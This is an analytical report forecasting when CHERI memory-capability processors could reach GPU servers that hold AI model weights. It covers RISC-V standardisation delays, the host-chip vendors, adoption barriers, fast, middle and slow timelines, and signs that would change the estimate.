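RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled the freeze for 15 June 2025. After a freeze, only serious errors justify a change. In April 2025 the draft was at version 0.9.5, and the base was then called RV64CH. In October 2025, after the planned ratification date, the architecture review committee was still discussing the base, its name and the organisation of the extensions with the CHERI group, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

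By April 2026 the draft had reached version 0.9.7. Kurd (2026), in *Standardisation Status*, reported that the committee's feedback had led his group to simplify how the processor reports exceptions, remove exceptions from jumps, and rename all the instructions and control registers. The group was still waiting for the final bit patterns that encode each instruction. He expected the review to finish that month and ratification to follow in the third quarter.

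That did not happen on time. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists freeze votes for other specifications in 2026 but none for CHERI by mid-August. In a vote that closed on 1 July, the steering committee gave the CHERI group another year by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions.

A crude extrapolation would put ratification later, in early 2028. In December 2024 ratification was expected in about eight and a half months, and in April 2026 it was expected in about five, so the group had moved three and a half months closer in sixteen months. At that rate the last five months of work would take nearly two years. The work could easily go faster, because the remaining tasks are mostly administrative. Moore (2026), in *CHERI is being standardised*, says the base mechanisms are ready for a standard, and RISC-V's planning tool allows roughly four months from the final architecture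 review to the end of public comment.

The new base will not run programs compiled for earlier CHERI processors. Anderson distinguishes it from Xcheri, the older encoding in Codasip's X730, and from CHERIoT's own encoding. Morello uses a fourth encoding. Most C and C++ source code can move between these encodings with a recompile, but every binary, test suite and compiler back end has to change. Kurd notes that compiler and simulator developers can merge their work into the main projects only after the encodings freeze, so the delay holds up software developers more than chip designers. CHERIoT's developers plan to adopt the Y base in version 2.0 and will keep supporting version 1.0 for years.

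Freezing the base would not give servers everything they need, because the draft classes CHERI support for hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, as experimental and not ready for ratification. Ordinary RISC-V already includes hypervisor support in its RVA23 profile, the standard set of features for processors that run Linux. According to RISC-V International's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a vice-president of NVIDIA said the company would not have considered bringing CUDA to RISC-V without that profile. A capability server chip will need an equivalent profile, which RISC-V plans to write separately.

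### Who makes the host processors

A handful of companies supply the CPUs in GPU servers, and most of them depend on an instruction set that someone else controls.

| Company | Host processors | Instruction set | Position on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | Xeon and EPYC | x86 | Working together on ChkTag, a form of memory tagging |
| NVIDIA | Grace and Vera | Arm | Bringing CUDA to ordinary RISC-V hosts |
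| Google | Axion | Arm | One of its engineers chairs RISC-V's CHERI interest group |
| Microsoft | Cobalt | Arm | Funds CHERIoT, for small controllers |
| Amazon | Graviton | Arm | DSIT's study counts it as a key firm for embedded devices |

Work on capabilities for x86 has barely started. *Let's make a standard* (Kurd, 2024) lists a "CHERI-x86 sketch" among the additions to Cambridge's own specification, and Anderson's chart of CHERI architectures shows x86 with a question mark. Intel and AMD would have to turn the sketch into a full design and agree on it, while they are still introducing ChkTag.

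Arm matters most, because NVIDIA and the three cloud companies all build processors for its instruction set. A company with the right licence can design its own Arm core, but it generally can't add something as large as capabilities without Arm's agreement. If Arm added capabilities to its main architecture, four of the most likely buyers could start adopting them immediately. Arm has experience from building Morello, and it helped to fund the Cambridge research. It told UKRI's evaluators that it was interested, which leaves the option open but doesn't commit it to a product.

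RISC-V has no such gatekeeper, but its use in servers is only beginning. Its annual report says the French cloud company Scaleway offered the first RISC-V cloud instances in 2025, and that data-centre chips with the RVA23 profile should appear in 2026. NVIDIA already uses RISC-V for the small control processors inside its GPUs. It announced the switch to RISC-V in 2016 and shipped about a billion RISC-V cores in 2024. NVIDIA could therefore try the Y base in GPU firmware, where it controls all the code, well before anyone builds a capability host.

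### What the adoption programme found

The British government also pays for a regular survey of CHERI's progress. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), which drew on interviews, news and public data, found that adoption is growing but that most organisations are still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots.

Software is ahead of hardware. Operating systems and compilers are improving quickly, while most organisations still work on FPGAs, development boards, prototype chips or early microcontrollers. The assessment lists the main barriers as limited production silicon, fragmented tools, a shortage of skills, gaps in certification, an unfinished standard and weak commercial demand. The skills shortage is plausible, since *Progress of CHERI* (Watson, 2025) estimates that the Cambridge research centre, which advises chip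 designers directly, has roughly 40 people.

In a talk on the interim results, *CHERI Adoption Programme*, Finney (2026) put silicon first among the blockers, especially chips that can run Linux. Standardisation and the supply chain came second, and the state of Linux third. All three blockers matter to a GPU host. According to the full assessment, the best near-term opportunities are in embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure, defence and research.

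The CHERI Alliance exists to promote CHERI, which makes its unfavorable findings more credible. There is some progress on Linux-capable chips. lowRISC's *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* describes an open design for a larger processor, which lowRISC is seeking partners to help manufacture. In 2024, Watson and colleagues expected CHERI to have an early effect in roots of trust, and the CHERI Alliance's *AI Doesn't Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries* notes that the next generation of the OpenTitan chip, Earl Grey 2, will support CHERI.

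### Seven steps to a capability GPU server

Bringing capability hardware to GPU servers requires a finished specification, a core, a server chip, a Linux distribution, a GPU driver with its libraries, qualification by the operator, and fleet replacement. Qualification means testing the complete server for speed, reliability and resistance to attack before it holds real model weights.

The durations below are assumptions based on some precedents. Arm needed 12 months to add capabilities to its N1 core, and the Morello boards shipped about three years after Britain announced the programme. Morello was a prototype built on an existing core, and nobody had to tune it for customers. Codasip spent over 40 person-years checking a much simpler core. Memory tagging went from specification to first product in four years, and CHERIoT took about as long from publication to a chip, although that chip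 is tiny.

The cases differ mainly in how much of the work has to wait for earlier steps. In the fast case, a company that controls most of its own hardware and software commits in January 2027 and works on everything at once. In the middle case, chip designers wait for the base specification, and the GPU vendor waits for sample chips. In the slow case, each step starts only after the previous one finishes, and one of those steps is adding virtual machine support to the specification.

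| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2027 | 2027 | 2027–2029 |
| Core design | 2027–2028 | 2028–2030 | 2030–2033 |
| Server chip | 2029 to mid-2030 | 2031–2032 | 2034–2036 |
| Linux distribution | 2027–2029 | 2029–2032 | 2037–2038 |
| GPU driver and libraries | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | 2032–2033 | 2039–2040 |
| Qualification | Second half of 2030 | 2034 | 2041–2042 |
| **First production use** | **January 2031** | **January 2035** | **January 2043** |
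| Fleet replacement | 2031–2032 | 2035–2038 | 2043–2048 |
| **Majority use** | **January 2033** | **January 2039** | **January 2049** |

The middle case takes eight years to reach first production use and twelve to reach majority use, so "about a decade" is a fair summary if somebody commits to a chip soon. If none of the steps overlapped, first production use would take 13 years in the middle case instead of eight, and ten in the fast case instead of four.

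The chain assumes an Arm or RISC-V processor. Intel and AMD have only a rough design to start from, so an x86 host would probably arrive a few years later.

In the middle case, the GPU driver delays first use. If NVIDIA started work on it one year earlier, first use would move to January 2034. Linux does not add to the delay, despite the gaps in today's port, because developers can work on emulators and FPGAs and finish alongside the chip.

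Capability hardware may be useful before most servers have it. An AI company could put its most valuable weights on the first few thousand capability servers and leave older models on ordinary ones. If a company doubled its number of servers every year, half of them would be new after one year, even if it retired none.

Even the fast case misses the end of the SL5 Task Force's 2028–2029 target by a year. If a company committed next month, AI tools cut the core design from two years to one, and the software was ready as soon as the chip was, the chip would arrive in mid-2029. Qualification would end in January 2030, still slightly too late. A plan for SL5 in this decade therefore can't depend on capability host processors. Companies that want them later would still have to act now, because designing the chip takes so much of the total time.

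### What could make it faster

AI agents should make the software steps much shorter. In the middle case, though, first use would come only a year earlier, in January 2034, even if agents finished the Linux distribution and the GPU driver on the day the chips arrived. If AI also halved the core design time to 18 months, first use would come in mid-2032. That speedup is plausible because much of the work on a new core is verification, and AI has recently become good at machine-checked proof. Manufacturing and testing physical chips will be harder to speed up.

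A company that controls its whole stack could avoid some of the delay. Google is the clearest candidate. It designs its own server processors and accelerators, has the source code for its TPU software, and employs Alexander Richardson, who leads the RISC-V interest group and sits on the CHERI Alliance's board. It wouldn't have to wait for NVIDIA, but it would still need Arm's agreement to add CHERI to its current processors. Similar control helped Apple move quickly to always-on memory tagging.

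Governments could also be the first customers. In April 2023, guidance from American, British and other national cybersecurity agencies named CHERI as an example of a secure hardware foundation (reproduced in the slides of Watson, Moore and Fuchs, 2024, *CHERITech'24*). DSIT's study advised British departments to recommend or require memory safety when they buy technology. Such a requirement needs an agreed definition, and CHERI Research Centre researchers are helping the European standards body ETSI to define memory safety and levels of assurance for it. A government that built its own secure AI data centre could then specify capability servers in its order.

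Cost is a minor obstacle. Finney cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that AI spending would total $1.5 trillion in 2025. If a capability server processor cost $1 billion to develop, which is only a guess, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of that total.

### What could stop it

The slow case still assumes that somebody builds the chip, and perhaps nobody will. DSIT concluded in 2024 that many of the significant barriers were economic rather than technical, and the 2026 assessment still lists limited commercial demand. A cloud company that moved first would pay for the design and porting and deal with the early bugs, while its competitors could wait and buy the improved second version. Security is also hard to sell, because customers can't easily see which attacks it prevented. Watson, Moore and Fuchs acknowledged this in 2024, along with the difficulty of changing a long supply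 chain and the very different speeds at which hardware and software develop.

Cheaper protection may also satisfy most buyers. If Intel and AMD ship ChkTag around 2029, capability servers in 2035 would compete with memory tagging that operators had already used for about six years and that does not require recompiling for a new kind of pointer. Accelerators that decrypt the weights without trusting the host would remove much of the remaining reason to buy capability servers. Even a feature in ordinary processors can disappear if too few people use it, as Intel MPX did.

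The case for CHERI also assumes that existing software can't be rewritten soon. Watson, Moore and Fuchs called a complete rewrite "nearly infinitely expensive" and said it would take at least 30 years. That was reasonable when people had to write the code. If AI can translate and check the important parts of a host's software in ten years, that work would finish in about 2037, two years before majority use of capability hardware in the middle case. Capabilities would still be useful for compartments and any remaining C code, but buyers would have less reason to wait for them.

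Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a company able to build a capability server processor commits to one before 2029, and a 70 per cent chance that such a project reaches GPU servers by 2036. The chance of first production use by 2036 is then roughly 21 per cent. Both inputs are guesses, and someone who expects governments to step in could reasonably double the first. The larger uncertainty is whether any company will commit, which the usual estimate of a decade doesn't account for.

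### Signs that would move the estimate

| By | Sign | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | RISC-V freezes the Y base | The middle case is on schedule |
| End of 2027 | A chip maker or cloud company announces a capability server processor | First use around 2034 or 2035 becomes likely |
| End of 2027 | FreeBSD 16.0 ships with CHERI support | A mainstream operating system can absorb the changes |
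| End of 2028 | Arm adds capabilities to its main architecture | NVIDIA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all start |
| End of 2028 | RISC-V ratifies CHERI support for hypervisors | A RISC-V server chip has a complete specification to follow |
| End of 2029 | NVIDIA tests CUDA on a capability processor | The GPU driver will not add a year to the middle case |
| 2029–2030 | Intel and AMD ship ChkTag, and operators switch it on | Capability servers become less likely |
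| 2029–2030 | Accelerators protect weights from a hostile host | Capability servers become much less urgent |

The timing depends most on when a company announces a CHERI server processor. Each year without an announcement delays the middle case by about a year, so if none has appeared by the end of 2029, first production use would move to about 2037. An announcement should count only if it names a processor and a shipping date. Arm has expressed interest for years, and Microsoft has praised and funded CHERI's small cores, but neither has promised a server chip.
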